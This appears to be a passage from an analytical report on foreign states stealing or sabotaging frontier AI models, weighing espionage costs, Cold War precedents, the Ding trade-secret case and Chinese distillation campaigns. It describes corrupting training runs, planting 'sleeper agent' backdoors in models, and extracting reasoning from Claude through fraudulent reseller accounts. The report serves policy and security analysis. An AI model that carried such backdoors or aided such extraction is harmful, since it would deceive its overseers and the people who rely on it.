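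A simple comparison could mislead if the Stasi had sent more spies into industries that were about to improve anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period, and again using cases where informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both analyses gave somewhat larger effects than the original comparison. Stolen information also had no effect on the gaps between West Germany and other developed economies, as expected if only East Germany benefited.

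The published study estimated that without espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a gain of about 15 per cent, and reports that the spying brought in roughly €10 billion a year. The spying was worthwhile, but West Germany remained far ahead.

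A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and the industries closest to West Germany's technological frontier gained the most. If the same holds for AI, a state would gain more from a few important methods than from a large number of ordinary documents, and China would benefit more than a country with no advanced AI companies. The comparison is loose because the Stasi mostly stole information that factories still had to turn into products, whereas stolen weights already work.

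Delay was a serious problem even in the 1980s, when technology advanced more slowly. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, a large East German optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The Stasi received a sample about 19 months later, in June 1988, and the technology for making the chip that September. A state that had to wait 19 months for a frontier AI model would probably be better off downloading an open one.

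Glitz and Meyersson also found that East Germany's industrial espionage tended to crowd out the country's own research, as measured by patents, but they still counted the programme a success because productivity rose overall. The historian Kristie Macrakis judged it a failure, because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and money went into stealing technology instead of developing it. The Diplomat's *How does industrial espionage affect economic growth* (2017) describes a similar pattern in the Soviet Union, where stolen technology often led to dead ends.

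A state that relied on stolen weights could run into the same trouble. Its engineers would get less practice at training frontier models, and if the lab later shut the spies out, the state would be left with an ageing copy and a weaker research programme. Stealing methods carries less of this risk, because engineers have to understand a method before they can use it.

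## Would a surge make theft a top intelligence priority?

A state runs few OC5 operations, so even a very valuable target may not be chosen for one. An intelligence service has to weigh an AI lab against everything else its best people could work on, such as a rival's submarines or the private conversations of that rival's president. A surge would plausibly raise the lab's priority. Outsiders can't see how a service ranks its targets, so the evidence for this is indirect and consists of incentives, one close historical precedent, and what governments did in 2026 when American labs announced unusually powerful models.

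### How a surge could change the ranking

The simplest reason a surge would make a lab a higher intelligence priority is that stealing its model would close a larger gap. A surge also makes a rival state less likely to catch up without theft. Suppose a frontier model would be worth $10 billion to the state, and the state's own companies have an 80 per cent chance of matching it soon enough. Stealing the model then adds only $2 billion on average, because the state would probably have had an equivalent anyway. If a surge cuts that chance to 20 per cent, the theft adds $8 billion, even though the model is worth no more than before.

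The state would also have less time. RAND describes an OC4 operation as taking a year and an OC5 operation as taking years, while a surge might last only months. A service that started from nothing when it noticed the surge would probably finish too late, so the state would be more likely to reassign specialists and use accounts, devices or employees it already controlled. The SolarWinds attackers similarly chose a small share of the organisations that had installed their back door for closer attention.

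### When the larger operation pays

A short formula shows what the state has to weigh. Let V be the value of a successful theft to the state, over and above what it would have had without one. Let p4 and p5 be the chances that an OC4 and an OC5 operation succeed, and C4 and C5 their costs. R is the extra cost the state expects from exposure if it mounts the larger operation. Moving from OC4 to OC5 is worthwhile when

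(p5 − p4) × V > (C5 − C4) + R.

At RAND's maximum budgets, an OC5 operation costs $0.99 billion more than an OC4 operation. RAND doesn't estimate the odds of robbing a frontier lab, so the chances of success used here, 30 per cent for OC4 and 70 per cent for OC5, are assumptions. If the state ignores the risk of exposure, the 40-point increase is worth the extra money only if V, the value of the theft, exceeds $0.99 billion ÷ 0.4, or about $2.5 billion.

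Exposure could be expensive. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reports that in July 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened unspecified sanctions against model developers found to have stolen intellectual property. China's Commerce Ministry promised to respond with "all necessary measures". If the larger operation raised the chance of exposure by 20 percentage points, and exposure cost the state $10 billion in lost trade and other damage, R would be $2 billion. V would then have to exceed $2.99 billion ÷ 0.4, or about $7.5 billion. R could also be negative, because although an operation with 1,000 people has more ways to leak, an OC5 team is also better at hiding.

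The budget leaves out the cost of giving up another target. If the same specialists could have earned the state $10 billion elsewhere, the threshold rises to about $32.5 billion. The lab's own security matters too, and not always in the direction one would expect:

| Assumptions | Gain in chance of success | Extra cost | V must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets only | 40 points (30% to 70%) | $0.99 billion | $2.5 billion |
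| Budgets and exposure | 40 points (30% to 70%) | $2.99 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Budgets, exposure and a lost target worth $10 billion | 40 points (30% to 70%) | $12.99 billion | $32.5 billion |
| Budgets and exposure; the lab stops most OC4 teams | 65 points (5% to 70%) | $2.99 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Budgets and exposure; the lab stops nearly all teams | 9 points (0% to 9%) | $2.99 billion | $33 billion |

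A lab that improves its security just enough to stop OC4 teams makes an OC5 operation more attractive, because the cheaper option no longer works. The lab is still safer overall, since its chance of losing the model to a single OC4 operation has fallen from 30 to 5 per cent. But an OC5 operation would still have a 70 per cent chance of success.

A weakly defended lab might never face an OC5 operation, because a state could repeat an OC4 operation instead. Four independent attempts with a 30 per cent chance each would give a 76 per cent chance of at least one success, for $40 million at most. That is a better chance of success than the assumed OC5 operation offers, at a twenty-fifth of the price. This holds only if the attempts are independent. If the lab keeps its weights on servers with no outside connection, the same barrier may defeat all four. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence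 Strategy*, claim that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. Reading a lab's messages is easier than copying its weights, but if they are right, an intelligence service could learn a great deal without using its best people.

### Are the labs already worth it?

The thresholds in the table are low compared with what governments and companies now expect from AI. The Cipher Brief cites an FBI estimate that Chinese theft of intellectual property and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. A threshold of $7.5 billion is little more than 1 per cent of that. The comparison is rough, since a thief may gain much less than the victim loses, but a leading lab could plausibly be worth $7.5 billion to a rival state even without signs of a surge.

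If foreign intelligence services already target AI labs, a surge would not create their interest. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argued that the labs were already "strategic sites targeted by rival intelligence services" and had more in common with private nuclear facilities than with drug companies. He thought it very likely that Chinese services were running sophisticated operations against them. He wrote this in August 2025, before Anthropic or METR had published any measurement of a speed-up.

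His evidence shows China's interest in American technology more clearly than it shows how high a priority stealing it is. The evidence includes a long record of Chinese technology theft, an indictment over AI secrets from Google, and a former FBI director's statement that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours. But an intelligence service can run many operations against American companies without assigning its best people to any of them.

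A surge could change whether a lab displaces another top target. Suppose a lab is worth $10 billion to a rival before the surge, which is above the $7.5 billion threshold but well below the $32.5 billion needed to displace the other target. If V grows in proportion to the lead that a theft would recover, the five-times surge in the earlier example multiplies V by seven, to $70 billion, and the lab goes to the top of the list. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, a four-month lead grows to 10 months and V to only $25 billion, so the lab would get more attention but not the OC5 operation. Proportional growth is a crude assumption, and a state that cared mostly about not falling hopelessly behind would value the last few months of the lead far more than the first.

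### Would states pay any cost?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that states would go further than any such calculation suggests. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that AI would become every intelligence agency's top priority and that agencies would "pay any cost" to get into the labs.

He did not think this was true of the models of the time. He thought stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would not do much for China. He worried most about China stealing an AI that could do the work of AI researchers, just as a lab was about to use it to improve AI very quickly. Even if China had been far behind, it could then run copies of the model to automate its own research, and the American lead would vanish. He thought the two countries would then race each other with almost no time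 for safety. He argued that a lead of one or two years would leave some margin for getting safety right, unlike a lead of one or two months.

If a government believed this, V would be the value of not losing a contest for military supremacy, and a difference of a few billion dollars would not matter. Aschenbrenner expected China to commit billions of dollars and thousands of people, and perhaps special-operations strike teams. That is more than RAND allows for even in its highest category.

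"Any cost" is hard to take literally. A state has a limited number of experts in breaking into isolated networks, and sending armed men to a Californian data centre could start a war. The claim also depends on what the government believes about AI. If political leaders see AI as just another important industry, their intelligence service will give it no more priority than that. Aschenbrenner himself thought that the Chinese leadership probably had not yet grasped the stakes or begun its most extreme efforts. He called this the "saving grace", because American labs only had to improve their security faster than China increased its spying.

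He was pessimistic about their chances of doing that alone. An unnamed security expert told him that if China made the theft its first priority, it could probably steal the weights even after a private crash programme. Only something like a government project would bring the chance down to single digits. The last row of the table shows that at those odds the state would have to value the theft at $33 billion, even if it gave up no other target. A government that saw the theft as a matter of survival might still go ahead.

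Hendrycks and colleagues agree with much of Aschenbrenner's account of the motive, and think superpowers will refuse to accept a large disadvantage in AI. But they reject his remedy because they think it is implausible that a lab could be made secure against a superpower. Closing every route could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign staff the labs depend on. They say Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They would instead aim to guard against terrorists, and against insiders who want to release a model for ideological reasons.

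Part of their reason is that they fear theft by a rival government less than Aschenbrenner does. They consider the public release of a model that could help make biological weapons potentially far worse, because anyone could then use it and nobody could take it back. A rival superpower would have its own reasons to keep such a model away from terrorists. This is a fair point about biological weapons, but it doesn't address his fear about the theft of an automated AI researcher, where the danger comes from the superpower's own haste.

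### Stopping the leader instead

A state that falls behind a surging lab has options besides theft, most obviously speeding up its own programme. This competes with espionage only to a limited extent, because the two need different resources. China's developers are short of advanced chips, which they could not easily get with a billion dollars from the spying budget, and wiretapping experts are not much use for training models. A government would probably do both, particularly since stolen methods are worth more to a state with a strong programme.

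Sabotage is a closer substitute for theft. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a technology executive. The paper argues that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, has a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. The rival may lose control of the AI, which endangers everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

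Their example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage on a developer's messages, phones and offices, then moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training runs or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants come next, followed by physical attacks on them and finally wider hostilities. They put stealing weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, above ordinary spying. If governments came to share that view, stealing weights would provoke a stronger response than stealing a design document, and R in the formula would be higher.

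Sabotage can do a lot for a state that is short of chips. In the earlier example, a rival starts 4 months behind and trails by 28 after the leader has run at five times the ordinary pace for 6 months. If sabotage stopped the leader for three of those months, the leader would make 15 months' worth of progress and the rival 6. The gap would be

4 + 15 − 6 = 13 months.

Sabotage would still leave the rival further behind than at the start, whereas theft could let it catch up completely. But sabotage would not require the rival to run anything it had stolen. This makes sabotage relatively more attractive to Russia than to China, since Russia has too few chips to get much out of a research model.

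Sabotage may also be cheap. Arnold cites a 2025 report in which the consultancy Gladstone AI described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. Sabotage can be hard to recognise too. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results vary unpredictably even without interference, so engineers may mistake an attack for bad luck.

A state could use the same access to a lab's network for theft or sabotage, but it would often have to choose between them. A corrupted model is not worth stealing, and sabotage that the lab notices may lead it to find and remove the spies. An intelligence service with good access to a surging lab would therefore have a strong reason to stay hidden and keep copying. It would have more reason to turn to sabotage if the lab shut it out, or if its government thought the lab was about to get too far ahead for copying to help. Better protection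 against theft could thus lead to more sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues make the related argument that extreme secrecy would raise the risk of escalation.

The Cipher Brief suggests a form of sabotage that would leave the model working. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that behave well in tests and badly later. A foreign service could try to plant such behaviour in systems meant for the American military or for power grids. A surge might make this more tempting, since the lab would be using its newest model to build the next one.

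How likely any of this is remains in dispute. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* presents the original argument as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer their critics with a more careful claim, that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage projects they saw as imminent threats to their survival. A state could make such a threat without carrying it out, and a lab could double its pace without imminently threatening any nation's survival, so a moderate surge seems more likely to bring espionage than sabotage.

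### The Soviet atomic spies

The closest historical precedent is Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Soviet government had two early warnings. Its agents in Britain began reporting on bomb research there in autumn 1941. In April 1942, the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from foreign journals, and urged him to start building a bomb.

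The warnings did not convince Soviet leaders to make the bomb a top priority. The Soviet Union was fighting for its survival and restarted its uranium research on a small scale later in 1942. The all-out effort began only in August 1945, about three years after the warnings, when the United States had destroyed Hiroshima. The historian David Holloway, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes at length, thought espionage would have helped the Soviet project even more if Soviet leaders had paid closer attention to what their spies sent them during the war.

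The spying went well anyway, because the two best sources volunteered. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to England, told a leader of the German Communist Party that he had information Soviet intelligence might want. Ted Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944, when he was 19. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Moscow got the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate sources, which helped convince it that the design was not an American trick. It also received plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and 162 micrograms of uranium-235.

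Hall told the KGB that he was helping because the Soviet Union should keep up with American progress, so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. If a surge put a lab far ahead, an employee might reason the same way and offer help to a foreign state that had not asked for it. The formula assumes that the chance of success depends only on what the state spends, but a surge could also raise that chance by frightening the lab's own staff.

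The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. Holloway estimated that without spies it could have built one by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that espionage saved any time, because Soviet scientists thoroughly checked everything they were given, but he accepts that it saved them "much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* sides mostly with Holloway, on the grounds that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That seems right, although Holloway's figure is an informed guess.

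If espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by even two years, it may also have brought forward the Korean War. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared that the Americans would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he now had a bomb that might deter them.

The precedent also shows how theft can weaken controls on materials. The Western Allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, and the Soviets would have struggled to extract enough uranium-235 from poorer ore for the simplest type of bomb. But they could use the poorer ore to make plutonium, and the stolen design showed them how to build a bomb with it. Export controls on chips have a similar weakness if a rival can steal methods for doing more with fewer chips.

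Stolen AI weights differ from stolen bomb designs in that they can be used sooner but lose their value faster. Fuchs and Hall handed over instructions, and the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories. Stolen weights work as soon as the thief has enough chips to run them. But a four-year-old AI model is close to worthless, whereas a bomb design from 1945 was just as destructive in 1949, so a state that waited three years to take an AI surge seriously would probably have missed it.

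The Soviet Union also had admirers in every Western country, and no government interested in AI has such a following today. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that modern spies will more often be motivated by nationalism, money or a belief that software should be free. Private companies impose lighter penalties than a wartime weapons programme did, so money may tempt more people. If AI progress comes mainly from larger computers, a few stolen ideas will be worth less than the plutonium bomb design was. A spy also cannot easily copy what experienced researchers know about which experiments are worth trying.

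### How governments reacted to Mythos

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 was a partial test of how states respond when a rival's lab jumps ahead. The test was only partial because Anthropic presented the model as unusually good at hacking, not as evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

The first Chinese reactions were calm. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translated comments from Chinese analysts and technology media, described the mood as slightly grudging esteem and found few people loudly doubting Anthropic's claims. American officials soon saw signs of a stronger reaction. According to La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic officials at a meeting in Singapore that month and pressed them to give China access, but they refused.

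The request was not official, but Ámbito's *China intentó acceder a un avanzado modelo de inteligencia artificial de Anthropic* reports that American officials thought it probably had Beijing's approval. Some in the Trump administration took it as a sign that China would try every possible way to get access to the model. This is an American interpretation of China's intentions, and a state that preferred not to steal would also ask openly. Some officials told La Nación's sources that the American lead had grown from about six months to between nine months and a year. Others were more cautious and recalled how quickly China had caught up before.

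In June the United States almost completely closed the lawful route. The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) reports that the government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic believed the government did this because it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Two weeks later, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), the Commerce Department let the company offer Mythos 5 to some approved partners. A ban like this raises V in the formula for any state it shuts out, because that state can no longer expect to buy access to the model.

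China's next steps were partly defensive. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July Beijing was considering its own law against AI theft, and that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to their models. A government that treats the theft of its own models as a national security threat presumably also understands what it could gain by stealing models from others.

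By August, officials in Beijing feared that the United States could use Mythos as a weapon against China and were asking why Anthropic would not sell it to them for normal purposes. The Business Times, relying on unnamed sources, says they planned no immediate action against American developers. They wanted a good atmosphere for Xi Jinping's September visit to the United States and hoped for a "win-win" result from talks on AI, but they were also drawing up possible sanctions in case Washington moved first. This fits a state that takes the risk of being caught seriously, at least before a summit. It is little evidence of what Chinese intelligence was doing in secret, since a service preparing a major theft would also want its government to look patient.

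The most telling reaction came from Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, the Chinese service that would probably lead an operation against an American lab. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in a September article as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking and a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used them against China. OpenAI had begun to release the stronger GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, perhaps too late for Chen's article to cover it.

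By September 2026, American models had the personal attention of China's intelligence chief. Chen's first warning was about political rumours and threats to the Party's ideology. The other five risks he listed were hacking; espionage and data leaks; American technology controls; the use of algorithms in governing; and military AI. He did not list AI that speeds up AI research. A public article may leave out what worries its author most. If this one reflected his concerns, Chen saw the American labs mainly as a source of cyberweapons, and the surge that Aschenbrenner expected states to do anything to obtain was not yet a high priority for him.

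## What have foreign actors already taken from AI companies?

American officials spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese companies and individuals of taking what American labs had made. The strength of the evidence depends on what was allegedly taken. A jury convicted a Google engineer of stealing know-how for building AI supercomputers, and three American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying model outputs in bulk. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a foreign actor stole a frontier model's weights.

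### Leaked weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the main American accusations since then have not included weight theft. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting proprietary models and source code. According to CNN, the group listed model weights among the "high-value targets". This is evidence that hackers are interested in weights, but it doesn't show that they have obtained any.

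Weights have leaked, though. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the files where anyone could download them. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral also appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

Neither leak was a theft by a state. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so the leakers did not have to break into a guarded server. The public also found out quickly because the leakers published the files, whereas a foreign intelligence service would normally keep a stolen model to itself.

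### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-documented theft of methods was by one employee, Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Ding took know-how about the hardware and software used to train models, but not the models themselves.

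Meanwhile, around June 2022, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer at a young Chinese company, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies as Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. In a document from that November, Zhisuan cited experience with Google's computing platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google identity card to make it look as though he was at the office. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023.

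On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would help the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood.

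The dates probably mattered, because Chhabria's order concerned what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files, from May 2022 to April 2023, and some of the strongest evidence of a link to the state came later. In late 2023 Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he wanted to help China reach an international level of computing power. He could have stolen the files to get rich and only later looked for government money.

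On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000.

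The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up investor) and three related firms. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denied investing in it, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

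Ding, one person with legitimate access, was an OC3 attacker on RAND's scale. In the August ruling, Chhabria described his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, although at the sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. According to the dates in the indictment, Ding uploaded files for more than 11 months. If an amateur could do that at one of the world's largest technology companies, an employee trained by a foreign intelligence service could probably do better. It is much less clear how much China gained from Ding's files. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models, but its claims to investors are poor evidence that it could reproduce Google's supercomputers.

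### Millions of questions to Claude

Chinese companies have taken far more in the form of model outputs. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. In April, the White House sent federal agencies a memo on the issue, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes.

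The most detailed government accusation came on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory from the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the NSA, the main American signals intelligence agency. The agencies named six Chinese companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The table combines Anthropic's own counts with details of the advisory from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

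| Company | What the agencies accuse it of extracting | When | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's February count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning, writing, agent skills and legal work, from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | From late 2024 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Programming and mathematics, from Claude and GPT | From mid-2025 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Step-by-step reasoning and data for reinforcement learning | No date reported | Over 13 million |
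| Alibaba | Skills for its Qwen models, from Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 | Not included |
| StepFun | Reasoning and programming | Late 2025 and early 2026 | Not included |
| Z.AI | Step-by-step reasoning, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | By mid-2026 | Not included |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it through resellers. These resellers run large networks of accounts and spread the requests among them. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. The resellers also mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The American agencies call such resellers "transfer stations" and say some automatically switched to another route whenever a provider blocked one.

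Each request could look harmless on its own. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its findings with complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write that reasoning out step by step. A developer can train its own model on such explanations, which are more useful than answers alone.

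Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against that company's product plans. Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also had a political interest in its conclusions, since it supports export controls on chips and argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for those controls. But the three agencies later made similar accusations against the same companies, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented or badly misread the pattern.

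MiniMax's campaign accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges with Claude, and DeepSeek's for about 1 per cent. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected 26 billion tokens, Moonshot 6.8 billion and DeepSeek 300 million. Epoch AI estimated that 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. On these assumptions, MiniMax and Moonshot took enough from Claude to copy a broad range of skills. DeepSeek took enough only for narrower ones, although it was also querying other companies' models.

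The agencies cited the campaigns to criticize DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3, because it leaves out the data the company got through distillation. Adding the price of that data would hardly change the total. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens cost $60,000. The criticism is much stronger if it refers to what American labs spent building the models that produced the data.

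China rejected the accusations. A spokesman for its embassy in Washington called them a deliberate attack on the development of China's AI industry, and foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations". Neither statement addressed the evidence against particular companies.

A better defence is that distillation is a normal technique. Anthropic itself calls it widely used and legitimate, and labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to the fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. American labs are also in a weak position to complain about copying, since authors and publishers have sued several of them for training on their work without permission. Still, a company that uses thousands of false accounts presumably knows that the seller would refuse to serve it.

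### Companies or intelligence services?

The agencies judged that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web points out, awareness is weaker than direction, and the agencies hedged even that. Officials can know that a company is copying a competitor's product and let it continue without ordering it, paying for it or lending it spies, so the judgment doesn't establish that the state itself was spying.

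The pattern also looks commercial. Six competing companies extracted overlapping skills from many of the same models, whereas a state programme could have collected the answers once and shared them. The companies wanted skills that sell, such as programming and customer service. Similarly, Ding was trying to start a company, and prosecutors have so far failed to show that he stole for Beijing.

Companies are less independent of the state in China than in the United States, though. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so an intelligence service could ask a company for its distilled data or for help in understanding stolen files. The companies' conduct is weak evidence that Chinese intelligence has stolen from a lab, but it does show that some Chinese companies would want stolen material and could use it.

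MiniMax's campaign is also the best public evidence of how quickly foreign companies react when an American lab improves. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax already had accounts, so it only had to change which model it queried. An intelligence service could perhaps change targets almost as fast if it already had access to the lab, but not if it first had to recruit an employee.

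### Are there Chinese spies inside the labs?

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, has said he is 90 per cent certain that there are Chinese spies inside AI labs. His claim carries some weight because employees may hear about security scares that never become public. But outsiders can't tell from a percentage what he saw or heard, or whether he was reasoning from China's obvious motive. Investigators would need something like a suspect, a record of suspicious access or a payment from a foreign service to confirm the claim. Ding is the closest public example, and the judge acquitted him of espionage.

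However, Coxon's number is not far-fetched. If the leading labs have 10,000 employees between them, and each is equally and independently likely to be a spy for China, a rate of about one spy per 4,300 employees gives a 90 per cent chance of at least one spy. That rate is well below one in 1,000, which is the upper limit on the share of Manhattan Project employees who were Soviet spies.

If only 50 of those employees can read the weights, the same calculation gives about a 1 per cent chance that at least one of the 50 is a spy. A real intelligence service would try to place or recruit people where they were most useful, so the true figure should be higher. But Coxon could be right even if the only spy worked in the sales department and had no access to the weights, so his claim is little evidence that spies can reach them. Algorithmic secrets are more exposed, because a spy might learn them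 from colleagues without access to the weights.

### What the lack of a confirmed weight theft means

The silence about stolen weights is reassuring only if a theft would probably have come to light by now. Let p be the chance, before considering the silence, that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Let d be the chance that the public would have heard about such a theft. After hearing nothing, the chance that it happened is

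p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d).

Suppose that p is 30 per cent, which is purely an illustration.

| Chance that the public would have heard | Chance of a theft, given the silence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |

Many of RAND's experts said the best-resourced attacks usually stay secret. If that holds for attacks on AI labs, the last row is the most realistic for a top-priority operation, and the lack of public reports hardly changes the estimate. The lack of reports is more informative about criminals and activists, who would often try to sell or publish a stolen model.

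Labs may also keep quiet about thefts they discover. In early 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data and the company believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI kept its models. A lab whose model weights were stolen might have stronger reasons to say nothing.

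Even when prosecutors bring a case, it takes time. Ding started uploading files in May 2022. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, almost two years later, and the jury convicted him nearly four years after the first upload. On that timetable, the public might not learn about a 2026 theft of model weights until 2028, and a surge could be over long before then.

The distillation campaigns are better evidence than the silence. A company with a copy of Claude's weights would have little reason to send Claude millions of questions through false accounts, since it could run the model on its own chips instead. Z.AI was still extracting answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, so it probably did not have the weights of either. The same reasoning applies to the other companies and the models they were questioning at the time.

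Chinese intelligence could still have stolen a model. It might hide the model from Chinese companies, because an engineer could talk or a new product could resemble the original too closely. It could still use the model for hacking or for analysing intercepted messages, but China's AI industry would lose much of the benefit of the stolen weights.

The low price of outputs is another reason the weights may not have been stolen. At the illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, MiniMax's 26 billion tokens would have cost about $390,000. RAND allows up to $10 million for an OC4 operation, about 25 times as much. The weights would be worth more than the outputs, but a company that wants a better programming assistant does not need to risk stealing them if it can buy most of what it needs.

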